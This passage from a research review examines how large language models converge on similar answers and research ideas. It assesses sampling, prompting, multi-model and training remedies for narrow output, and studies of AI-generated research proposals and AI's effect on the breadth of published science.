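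Models also agree on questions that have right answers, but some of that agreement only reflects accuracy. Two models that each get 90% of a test right must agree on at least 80% of it. Researchers therefore look at the questions that both models get wrong. With four options, the baseline is a third, which is how often two models would match if they guessed at random among the three wrong answers. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard when both were wrong. Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, compared 50 models on prediction tasks and found them similar but well short of uniform. These figures cannot be compared with the 80% for the river metaphor, because an open-ended prompt has no wrong answers to isolate and no fixed list of options from which to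 calculate a baseline, and models that make the same mistakes in an exam might still favour different metaphors.

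## Attempts to widen the range of answers

Much of the narrowing happens in post-training, so training the model differently is an obvious remedy, but only its developer can do that. Everyone else can change how the software samples words, reword the request, ask for several answers at once, or collect answers from several models. These changes are inexpensive and take effect immediately. Researchers disagree about how much variety they add, and it is often unclear whether the ideas differ or only the wording.

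### Changing how words are drawn

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, including those that turn a sentence into nonsense. Min-p sampling addresses this by discarding every token whose probability is too far below that of the most likely one. Token $i$ stays in the draw only if

$$p_i \ge m \cdot \max_j p_j$$

where $m$ is a fixed fraction such as 0.1. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.95, the cut-off is 0.095 and no other token can reach it. If the most likely token has a probability of only 0.05, the cut-off drops to 0.005 and dozens of tokens may stay in. The sampler therefore leaves room for chance where the model has no strong favourite. Nguyen and colleagues, who introduced min-p in 2024, claimed that it produced better and more varied text than the usual samplers.

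Jiang and colleagues tried min-p in their survey, with $m = 0.1$ and a temperature of 2. Fewer similarity scores exceeded 0.9 than with ordinary sampling, but 61.2% still exceeded 0.8. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

Schaeffer and colleagues object that this does not follow. One sampler's failure is not evidence about other changes made after training, such as rewording the request, and the survey did not test any changes to training itself. They also doubt that min-p increases variety.

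They base that last objection on *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), an earlier reanalysis by some of the same researchers. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people had rated the quality and variety of texts produced with min-p, top-p and plain temperature sampling. The original paper left out the ratings for plain temperature sampling, a third of the data. It also pooled all conditions into one statistical test, including some with top-p set to 0.1, which removes nearly everything except the most likely token. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch excluded those conditions and compared min-p with each of the other two methods separately, at three temperatures, on both quality and variety. Five of the twelve comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% level, but only one, on quality, still did after a correction for the number of tests.

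This is enough to reject the claim that min-p is consistently better, but it does not show that min-p has no effect. Its average rating was higher in all twelve comparisons, which could happen if it had a small advantage that 53 raters were too few to confirm. However, the comparisons are not independent, because the same people rated everything. Nguyen and colleagues later ran a second experiment, in which min-p led only at settings where its text was worse and less varied than at other settings. A user who wants variety therefore has little reason to switch to min-p. The survey's result is weak evidence about training either way, because results from a sampler that adds little variety can't show that stronger methods would fail.

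In the revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call training "another crucial component" alongside changes to sampling, and they still introduce min-p as a strategy for increasing variety. Their remaining argument for training is that users would not need to choose and configure a sampler. This argument is reasonable for samplers, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company can reword prompts inside its own product without the user doing anything.

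### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of rewording a prompt. Before collecting any answers, they wrote five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic. One only adds the word "creative", another asks for an original metaphor without clichés, and a third asks for inspiration from an unexpected domain. The fourth tells the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth tells it to consider what most language models would write and then take a different approach. The test covered 12 topics and 15 models, with 50 answers for each combination of prompt, topic and model, or 54,000 answers including those to the original prompt.

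The poet persona had the largest effect.

| Measure | Plain request | Poet persona |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, answers from one model | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, all answers on a topic | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Participation ratio, all answers on a topic | 13.8 | 44.8 |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 |

All five rewordings raised the average effective rank, both within models and in the pooled answers. Length does not explain the gains, because the rewording with the largest effect also produced the shortest answers. The number of ideas also rose, but that increase could easily be due to chance (the smallest p-value was 0.39). Effective rank measures how many directions the answers vary in. New vocabulary or sentence structure can raise it without adding an idea, so the models may have written more inventive sentences about the same few comparisons.

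There is some evidence that the ideas changed too. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. The share of all answers that it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. An answer built on an unusual comparison is probably harder to classify, so the count may miss some of the ideas the rewordings brought out. Alternatively, the unclassified answers may have been too obscure to express a clear idea. Quality ratings would help separate these explanations, but the team did not collect any.

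The rewordings also reduced repetition within models more than similarity between them. Measured by Rao's entropy, answers became more varied within models, but the models' average answers did not spread further apart.

### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed along with their theory of typicality bias. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, for example, instead of one, with a probability for each, then draws one or keeps them all. Even a model that always gives its most likely reply can produce variety this way, because the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes. The model writes these probabilities as text, and they may not match the ones the software uses to draw tokens. The team argues that asking for probabilities leads the model to reproduce the spread of answers it learned before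 post-training more closely than asking for a plain list does.

The test used 30 answers per prompt, collected either in 30 separate requests or in six requests for five answers each. The first three columns below give one minus the mean cosine similarity, as a percentage. The last three give people's ratings of pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Poems, rated | Stories, rated | Jokes, rated |
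|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling increased the embedding measure by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list without probabilities produced 59 to 89% of that gain. Human ratings showed a different pattern for poems and stories. Raters found stories from a plain list hardly more varied than stories requested one at a time, and most of the improvement came when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For jokes, the plain list produced nearly all of the improvement. Raters were told to judge variety by features such as plot, style, or a joke's set-up and punchline, so their ratings suggest that more than the wording changed.

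The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the answers for quality. Plain lists and basic verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Larger models improved on their usual quality when the prompt told them to reason first or asked for further batches in the same conversation. Asking for too many answers at once reduces quality, so the team kept to five. When a user needs only one answer, the model still generates four that go unused.

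Another test examined whether the added variety was useful for training. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition maths problems under each method, a second model solved them, and the team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the solutions. The small model's average score on three maths benchmarks was 27.2% before this training, 26.1% after training on problems requested one at a time, 30.5% with problems from plain lists, and 32.7% with verbalized sampling. The higher scores suggest that the problems probably differed in more than wording, although the methods may also have produced problems of different difficulty.

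A later paper, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), reported less favourable results for verbalized sampling when it compared the method with a prompt that asks for all the answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers that each model covered when it could give up to 50 answers.

| Instruction | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In the request, no probabilities | 88.6 | 89.8 |
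| In the request, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| In the system prompt, no probabilities | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| In the system prompt, with probabilities (the original method) | 79.2 | 68.6 |

Asking for probabilities raised Llama's coverage in both prompt positions, but it lowered GPT-4o's coverage in one position and barely changed it in the other. Moving the instruction out of the system prompt had a larger effect than adding probabilities. The paper concludes that verbalized sampling performs about as well as the plain request or worse. This test used simple questions, where a model can keep naming answers until it runs out. The result therefore doesn't contradict the human ratings of stories, but it suggests that asking for many answers is the more dependable part of the method.

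### Personas and revision in steps

Companies that want many product ideas have tried more elaborate prompts. Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch compared a range of them in 2024. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, two strategies gave the largest gains. One assigns the model a persona, such as Steve Jobs. The other, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and then expand them into ideas.

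Deng, Brucks and Toubia wrote *A Cognitive Framework* to explain why these strategies work and how to combine them. They distinguish two problems. Separate conversations start with similar ideas because a model pools everyone's knowledge. Within a conversation, early ideas steer later ones, an effect psychologists call fixation in people. For example, a list of fitness products that begins with a progress tracker tends to continue with more sensors and tracking. Personas should help with the first problem, and revision in steps with the second.

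In experiments by Deng and colleagues, 99 people and 99 separate GPT-4o conversations each produced ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. For the main results, a language model assigned each idea to one of nine areas of fitness, one of nine psychological needs and one of ten product forms, which allows 810 combinations. The researchers chose this method over embeddings because embeddings partly measure phrasing. Their encoder gave a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope a similarity of 0.71, but gave two people's suggestions to eat more fruit only 0.37.

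The table counts the different combinations in each set of ideas. The second column uses 83 sessions because 83 people remained in the version with stepwise revision after the team excluded 17 for very short answers or too much time off task. The last column measures fixation as the average number of new categories each further idea adds, with a maximum of three.

| Source of ideas | Combinations, 99 sessions | Combinations, 83 sessions | New categories per idea |
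|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 196 | 1.02 |
| People, revision in steps | – | 184 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | – | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | – | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, revision in steps | – | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas and revision in steps | – | 240 | 1.07 |

The creative personas were well-known fitness entrepreneurs. The ordinary ones were drawn at random from a public collection and included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. Deng and colleagues argue that famous entrepreneurs often appear together in text, so their names lead the model to closely related ideas, whereas random people lead it to more distant ones. But an ordinary persona also kept each conversation closer to its starting point, as the 0.88 figure shows. Revising in steps offset this, and using ordinary personas with stepwise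 revision produced 22% more combinations than people did.

By this measure, a model can exceed human variety, and the extra variety is in content. The size of the margin is less certain. With revision in steps, the model wrote all ten ideas at once, and the gain over personas alone was smaller when the team had it write them one at a time. The model's ideas also covered only 27 of the 28 categories, while people's covered all of them. More importantly, the study did not measure the quality of the ideas. A persona with no connection to fitness could lead to products that few people want. Similarly, in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, students' ideas were less appealing the further they were from GPT-4's.

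These remedies were more necessary for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The first ideas from ten fresh conversations with it covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for ten people. A single idea covers three categories, so most of these conversations must have begun with nearly the same idea. The ranking of the prompting strategies stayed the same.

### Planned directions for parallel sessions

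A randomly chosen persona may suit the task badly. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) instead have the model divide up the task by proposing five broad directions in response to a single planning request. The software then runs many sessions in parallel, with an equal number for each direction and no access to one another's answers.

They compared this with simple repetition and with methods that generate a first set of answers, show the model one to three of them, and ask for something different. They also tested adding one sentence that asks for a response that stands out from others generated for the same task. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced short stories, slogans and alternative uses for objects, with 150 answers for each prompt and method. Relative to simple repetition, the first three columns show the increase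 in mean cosine distance, and the last shows the number of tokens.

| Method | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tokens, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added sentence only | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.1× |
| Best method using earlier answers from other sessions | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 3.7× |
| Five directions and the added sentence | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 1.6× |

Planned directions matched or beat the methods that show the model its earlier answers, and cost less than half as much with GPT-5.4. They also spread answers more evenly across clusters in the embedding space. By that measure, seven or eight answers from a planned set were typically as varied as all 150 from simple repetition.

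The mean distance is somewhat biased towards this method. With 30 answers in each of five directions, about four-fifths of all pairs join answers from different directions, so separating the directions raises the mean even if the answers within each one still repeat. Showing earlier answers produced a larger increase in the distance between each answer and its nearest neighbour, so it may be better for removing near-duplicates.

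Ibrahim and colleagues found that automatic quality scores held steady or improved with the combined method. The slogan score is higher for phrases that don't recur in other slogans, so it comes close to measuring variety itself, but the result also held without the slogans. All the variety measures use embeddings, and no people rated the answers. The gain in variety probably extends to content, since the directions differ in content by design, but the researchers did not count distinct ideas.

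### Combining models from several companies

Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not add real variety if the models' training overlaps. The similarities in their survey suggest that the variety gained by adding a second company's model depends on which models are combined. By that measure, adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to GPT-4o's would widen the set about twice as much as adding DeepSeek-V3's.

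The data on the twelve metaphor topics allow a rough comparison at equal numbers of answers. Within a single model, the average distance between two answers was 0.195. The pooled Rao's entropy was about 0.34. Pairs from the same model make up a fifteenth of it and have an average distance of about 0.19, counting each answer's pairing with itself. If $x$ is the average distance between answers from different models, then

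$$0.34 = \tfrac{1}{15}(0.19) + \tfrac{14}{15}\,x$$

which gives $x \approx 0.35$. One answer from each of 15 models would therefore be nearly twice as spread out as 15 answers from a typical one of them.

It is unknown how much of that spread consists of different ideas. If every model uses a river in 80% of its answers, two answers will both use one 64% of the time, whether they come from the same model or different models. Mixing models adds ideas only when the models favour different ones, but it can add differences in length and phrasing even when they favour the same ones.

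Mixing also seems to add less once each model has written a long list. In the study of product ideas by Terwiesch and colleagues, the pool from four models had a variety of 0.763, compared with 0.679 for ideas from GPT-4o's lists and an average of about 0.74 for the four models on their own, as implied by the pool's figures. Much of the pool's advantage over GPT-4o therefore seems to come from using models with more varied lists, and little from mixing.

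These comparisons hold the number of answers fixed, but models differ in price and in how much they write. A cost-matched test would give the same budget to a mix of models and to the best single model with its best prompt, then count the distinct, useful ideas from each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* explores a related option, a program called a router that chooses which model to sample.

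### Training for variety

The formula for preference training from the previous section shows what happens if developers reward variety directly. Suppose they add a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy of the model's answers, $-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)$, to the objective. With true quality $u(y)$, typicality bias $\alpha$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\frac{\beta+\alpha}{\beta+\lambda}}\; e^{\frac{u(y)}{\beta+\lambda}}$$

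When $\lambda$ equals $\alpha$, the bonus exactly cancels the bias. The exponent on $\pi_0$ is then 1, so equally good answers keep the proportions they had before training. But the bonus also makes training respond less to quality. If $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are all 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer with a quality advantage of 0.3 by $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$, compared with $e^{3} \approx 20$ if there were neither bias nor bonus.

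An entropy bonus also treats every rewording as a different answer, so a model could earn it by describing the same river in more ways. Developers therefore need another definition of variety. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods, several of them from 2025, that train models to prefer answers that are both rare and good, often by selecting the training data. For example, a developer can sample several answers to a prompt, discard the poor ones, and mark a rare answer as preferred over a common one. This counteracts typicality bias in the preference data itself. Whether the model learns new ideas or new phrasings depends on how the developer measures rarity.

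Another approach is to control variety through the input. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which uses reinforcement learning to tie different kinds of answer to special input tokens. Changing the token should then change the answer, so variety does not depend on random sampling. The method borrows from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together. The paper evaluates both capability and variety.

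*PRISM* (2026) also trains a model whose variety users can adjust, but it aims to help reinforcement learning as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and is trained to make the successful attempts more likely. If all the attempts are variants of one solution, the model learns little from comparing them, and progress stalls. According to the paper, PRISM preserves variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, while models that start from standard supervised fine-tuning lose it.

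*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* showed that supervised fine-tuning can also widen a model's answers if the examples are varied enough. Good, varied examples are hard to collect for every kind of request. Mathematics and code avoid part of the problem because a program can check an unusual solution, but a person or a reward model has to judge an unusual metaphor, and either may prefer a familiar one.

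## Duplication and narrowness in AI-generated research ideas

A researcher who needs one good idea can tolerate a lot of repetition if generating thousands of ideas and discarding most of them takes few resources. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) built a system on this principle in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* The system produced an early count of how often a model repeats its own research ideas.

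### Four thousand ideas on one topic

The system covered seven topics in language research, such as prompting methods that reduce factual errors. For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrieved up to 120 papers, scored them for relevance, and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Each request contained six example ideas and ten papers chosen at random from those with the highest scores. It also listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

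Si and colleagues embedded the ideas with the encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and counted an idea as a duplicate if its cosine similarity with any earlier idea on the same topic exceeded 0.8. They chose this threshold by reading pairs of ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas (5%) were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of non-duplicates levelled off.

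The model produced all these repeats with its earlier titles in its context. In the studies of everyday questions and product ideas, keeping earlier answers in context brought models close to human variety, but those lists had eight or a hundred entries, and the method evidently stops working somewhere before 4,000.

The count depends heavily on the threshold, though, and 0.8 is not a natural boundary between ideas. The rule also becomes stricter as the pool grows, because the 3,000th idea counts as a duplicate if it resembles any of the previous 2,999. Those include ideas already marked as duplicates, so if a second idea resembles the first and a third resembles the second, the third is a duplicate even if it is quite unlike the first. Any source of ideas, including people, would show some levelling off under this rule on so narrow a topic. Measuring how much would take several thousand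 human ideas on the same topic, but the study had only 49 across all seven topics.

Experts wrote those 49 ideas, one each, and 79 experts reviewed them alongside the system's ideas without knowing which were which. On a scale from 1 to 10, the human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty and the system's top-ranked ideas 5.64. The system's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

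The ideas could receive high novelty scores despite a 95% duplicate rate because no reviewer saw the full pool. The system removed duplicates before ranking the ideas, and each reviewer read about four. If the pool held forty versions of one proposal, the reviewers saw at most one of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that automate research, notes that SciMON and Nova, two systems designed to make ideas more novel or varied, work within a single run and do not check for repetition across runs or users.

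The novelty result compares selected machine ideas with fairly ordinary human ones. Of the 49 experts, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the experts placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The selection may not have helped the machine much, since the best automatic ranker agreed with reviewers only 53.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, each spending more than 100 hours. When reviewers judged the finished projects, the human ideas scored higher than the machine ideas on many measures.

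### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose a model has $K$ ideas on a topic and picks each with equal probability. One draw misses a particular idea with probability $1 - 1/K$, and $n$ independent draws all miss it with probability $(1-1/K)^n$. The average number of distinct ideas after $n$ draws is therefore

$$D(n) = K\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n\right)$$

For $K = 200$, this gives about 127 distinct ideas after 200 draws, 173 after 400 and 199 after 1,000. The chance that the next draw is a new idea is 13% after 400 draws and less than 1% after 1,000.

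Models have favourites, however. If idea $i$ has probability $p_i$, the formula becomes

$$D(n) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(1 - (1-p_i)^n\right)$$

As an example, let ten favourites out of 200 ideas share 80% of the probability equally, while the other 190 share the remaining 20%.

| Draws | Distinct ideas, all equally likely | Distinct ideas, ten favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 127 | 46 |
| 400 | 173 | 75 |
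| 1,000 | 199 | 134 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 197 |

When a model favours some ideas over others, the number of distinct ideas climbs slowly and keeps climbing for much longer. Between the 1,000th and the 4,000th draw, about one draw in 47 produces a new idea. A third of the model's ideas have yet to appear after 1,000 draws, but anyone who stopped there would conclude that few were left.

Both columns end near 200, so the final count from Si and colleagues cannot distinguish a model that has run out of ideas from one that keeps returning to its favourites. The difference matters because a reworded prompt can bring out rare ideas, whereas a model that has run out needs new material, such as different papers to read. (The formula is also only an approximation here, because the draws were not independent: each request listed the earlier titles and contained a different selection of papers.)

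Adding a critic or a ranking step does not make a model generate more varied ideas. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, observe that such steps choose among ideas the model has already produced and leave its probabilities unchanged. They also asked 12 models from four providers for hypotheses in two areas of natural science and found that the answers converged in meaning. They consider this consistent with preference training narrowing the models' outputs, although agreement between fully trained models could equally come from overlapping training data.

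### Newer models, and how often researchers overlap

No one seems to have repeated the full 4,000-idea count with a 2025 or 2026 model. The closest is a small pilot in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026). Claude Haiku wrote one research direction for each of 24 researchers, and at the same 0.8 threshold the directions fell into 22 groups. Assuming the model drew from equally likely ideas, the formula estimates that there were about 130 of them, but with only two repeats, anything from about 40 to more than 1,000 would fit. Even two repeats are notable because the directions were meant to suit different people, but the pilot provides little evidence about how a larger pool would behave.

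*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measures how often researchers overlap with one another, a baseline that the duplicate count lacks. The study collected over 90,000 research proposals from agents running on six models. The agents could search only papers published through 2025, in four areas of computer science. The study compared these proposals with papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

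A language model summarised every proposal and paper under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A judge model then compared each document with its closest neighbours in the same set and marked the headings on which they agreed. Agreement on a rarely shared heading, such as the research plan, carries more weight than agreement on a commonly shared one. The score is the weighted share of headings that no neighbour matches, so 100% would mean no overlap on any heading.

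| Source | Machine learning systems | Code generation | World models | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers from 2026 | 85% | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout, given only the area | 35% | 43% | 35% | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout, given topics and earlier proposals | 72% | 64% | 63% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, given only the area | 17% | 15% | 19% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, given topics and earlier proposals | 53% | 52% | 53% | 63% |

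On this scale, human papers overlap with their neighbours by 12 to 16%, while proposals from Gemini agents given only the area overlap by more than 80%. If anything, the set sizes understate this gap, because a larger set gives each document more chances to have a close neighbour. The human sets had 1,136 to 5,188 papers, while each combination of model, area and method had about a thousand proposals on average.

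Published papers probably understate how often researchers independently have the same idea. Someone who finds their idea already in print will usually change it or drop it, so some of the duplication disappears before publication. An agent in a separate session gets no such warning. The rows with topics and earlier proposals are closer to real working conditions, and the gap is much smaller there. In machine learning systems, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% under those conditions, four points below the human papers.

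Variety did not bring the proposals closer to the research people went on to pursue. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much of the human papers' content the proposals matched. The average was 18% of the level at which human papers match one another, and populations up to 17 times larger levelled off well below the human level. Agents often took up the same problems as people but seldom arrived at the same concrete approach. In a blind review, experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled, which Zhong and colleagues interpret as a sign of weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities. The low ratings may also reflect a preference among reviewers for ideas like those their field already pursues.

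Models repeat themselves much less when every request starts from different papers. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five agent designs and five models. Each run began with five related papers. Within an area, the mean cosine distance was 0.554 between ideas and 0.599 between the human starting papers, a gap of 7.5%. The models' ideas were closer together than the human papers in 11 of 12 fields, all but mathematics. Ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap.

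The study's design partly explains the small gap, because ideas that start from varied papers inherit some of that variety. The ideas also stayed close to their starting papers. Only 10.5% included a research question that was absent from those papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method. The average distance between an idea and its starting papers was 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of them. That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because a paper can cite another in passing and be about something else.

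### Which kinds of ideas models prefer

Ideas can differ from one another and still be of one type, like the sculptor and the weaver as metaphors for time. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, looked for this repetition of type. They started from 11,683 published papers, about half from three machine learning conferences and half from the journal Nature Communications, which covers the natural sciences.

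For each paper, a language model extracted the central idea as a motivation and a method. It also identified the earlier works, six on average, that had most directly shaped the idea. Nine models then received the titles and abstracts of those earlier works, but not the paper itself, and each proposed one new idea. Each set of earlier works therefore has one human idea and nine model ideas.

Chen and colleagues classified the ideas by motivation and method, with seven categories for each. The motivation could be a contradiction, a missing explanation, an overly narrow assumption, missing evidence, unconnected literatures, a risk of failure, or a shortage of resources. The method could be synthesis, extension to new conditions, protection against failure, formal derivation, measurement, building a tool or system, or optimisation.

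They report the spread as Shannon entropy divided by its maximum, so a value of 1 means all seven categories are equally common. Raising 7 to the power of this value gives the effective number of categories.

| | Human ideas | Range across nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate literatures | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method is synthesis | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Normalised entropy, motivations | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
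| Effective number of motivations | 6.1 | 2.9–4.4 |
| Normalised entropy, methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
| Effective number of methods | 6.0 | 4.1–5.5 |

People use nearly the full range of reasons for doing a study and ways to do it. Models use a much narrower range of reasons and a somewhat narrower range of ways. Models also choose synthesis as the method more often than people do, mostly in machine learning, where it is the method in 35.5 to 59.9% of model ideas and 6.6% of human ones. For the Nature Communications papers, the figures are 8.8 to 19.5% for models and 3.4% for people.

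A narrow set of ideas was not always a poor one. The model that labelled the ideas also rated how precisely each one identified a bottleneck and how generic it sounded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better than the human papers on both ratings, but 47% of its ideas proposed connecting separate literatures.

Letting a model reason at length before it answers made the preference stronger in the two models that Chen and colleagues tested.

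| | Qwen3-8B | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connects separate literatures | 49.7% | 71.1% | 52.2% | 59.1% |
| Method is synthesis | 38.7% | 52.2% | 22.5% | 30.7% |
| Effective number of motivations | 3.6 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

An exception was the Nature Communications papers, on which both models spread their methods slightly more evenly with reasoning than without it. But these results give no evidence that longer reasoning leads a model away from the kind of idea it proposes most often.

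Chen and colleagues then used a language model to reduce each human idea and each idea from the same two models to one sentence without technical detail, and compared the main verbs. The verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of model ideas and 2.4% of human ideas, and "replace" in 0.9% of model ideas and 9.1% of human ideas. Human papers more often change one part of an existing method or separate two things that earlier work had treated as one.

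The two models also favoured some of the same subjects. They accounted for 95% of the occurrences of multi-omics integration, which combines several kinds of biological data, compared with the 67% expected from an even split among the three sources. When both models started from the same earlier works, their ideas had a mean similarity of 0.83 to each other, compared with 0.72 between Qwen's ideas and the human ones and 0.78 between DeepSeek's and the human ones. So beyond a shared tendency towards synthesis, the two models tend to combine the same papers in similar ways.

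These analyses describe the pattern in more detail but don't explain its cause. One of them fits poorly with the idea that models blend everything they receive, because model ideas mostly resembled a few of the earlier works, while human ideas resembled them more evenly. This difference may only reflect how the team built the sets, since it picked the earlier works to fit the human idea.

### Whether the comparison is fair

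The human ideas had survived selection by their authors and by reviewers, whereas the models' ideas were first attempts. Perhaps researchers also think first of connecting two literatures and later discard the thought. One can work out how strong the selection would have to be. Suppose 47.1% of researchers' unfiltered ideas were of the connecting kind, as for the least affected model. To bring that share down to the published 12.1%, such ideas would have to be less likely to reach print than others by a factor of

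$$\frac{0.471/0.529}{0.121/0.879} \approx 6.5$$

The same calculation gives 5.4 for synthesis as a method. Peer review alone is unlikely to filter that strongly, but researchers drop many ideas before they write anything, so selection could plausibly explain part of the gap.

Hindsight adds to the problem because a paper describes an idea after the experiments, when its authors know which part mattered. A plan to combine two methods may become a paper about one component that had to be replaced. The extraction prompt called specifically for the innovation, the departure from earlier work and the key insight, which favours the sharper, later version of the idea.

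The task also pushed the models towards synthesis. Each model received about six papers that had all contributed something concrete to the human idea, and it had to build a proposal from those papers alone. Combining them was an obvious response. The prompt also described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas". When Chen and colleagues removed that wording, the share of Qwen3-8B's ideas that connected literatures fell from 49.7% to 44.9%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rose from 52.2% to 54.5%. The wording therefore had little effect, but the rest of the task stayed the same. Replacing abstracts with summaries of the full papers made both models connect literatures slightly more often. The study had no control group of researchers who received the same abstracts and had to propose an idea on the spot.

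GPT-5.4-mini, itself one of the nine models, assigned all the labels. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers, and their agreement with it was 0.84 for motivations and 0.81 for methods, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. These figures are probably too high, because the checkers could see the model's label when they judged it and the team had used the same 150 papers to refine the categories. The model might also label a proposal as synthesis because it contains the word "integrate", even when the proposal rests on something else, and a habit of phrasing would then look like a difference in content.

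The gap in motivations is at least 35 percentage points, appears in all nine models and in both halves of the data, and persists when the prompt is changed, so only a large error could explain all of it. This is strong evidence that current models over-produce ideas of this kind when given a set of papers. It is still unknown how much narrower the models are than researchers doing the same task.

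### Evidence from published science

Repetitive proposals may have little effect on science if researchers ignore them. Published papers show what researchers did. The largest study of these papers, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

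Hao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI as a research method. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of those examined. They then placed papers in an embedding space built for scientific text, drew samples, and measured the diameter of the region each sample covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. It was also smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

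They summarize this result as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics studied by 4.63%. The measurement supports only the more limited claim that papers using AI cover a smaller range of topics than papers that do not. Adding such papers to a literature does not by itself make it narrower. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, would probably also cover a smaller range than the rest of science, and a comparison with another widely used method would show whether AI is unusual. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Hao and colleagues found that AI use concentrates where data are plentiful, so researchers may choose their topic before they choose the tool.

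The study can't isolate the effect of language models. Most of the period it covers predates them, and the methods it found most often include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and convolutional networks, which are widely used on images. Hao and colleagues call their results for generative AI preliminary. More fundamentally, the classifier looks for AI in a paper's stated methods. A biologist who got a hypothesis from a chatbot and tested it in the lab would have no reason to mention the chatbot in the abstract, so the classifier would count the paper as one without AI.

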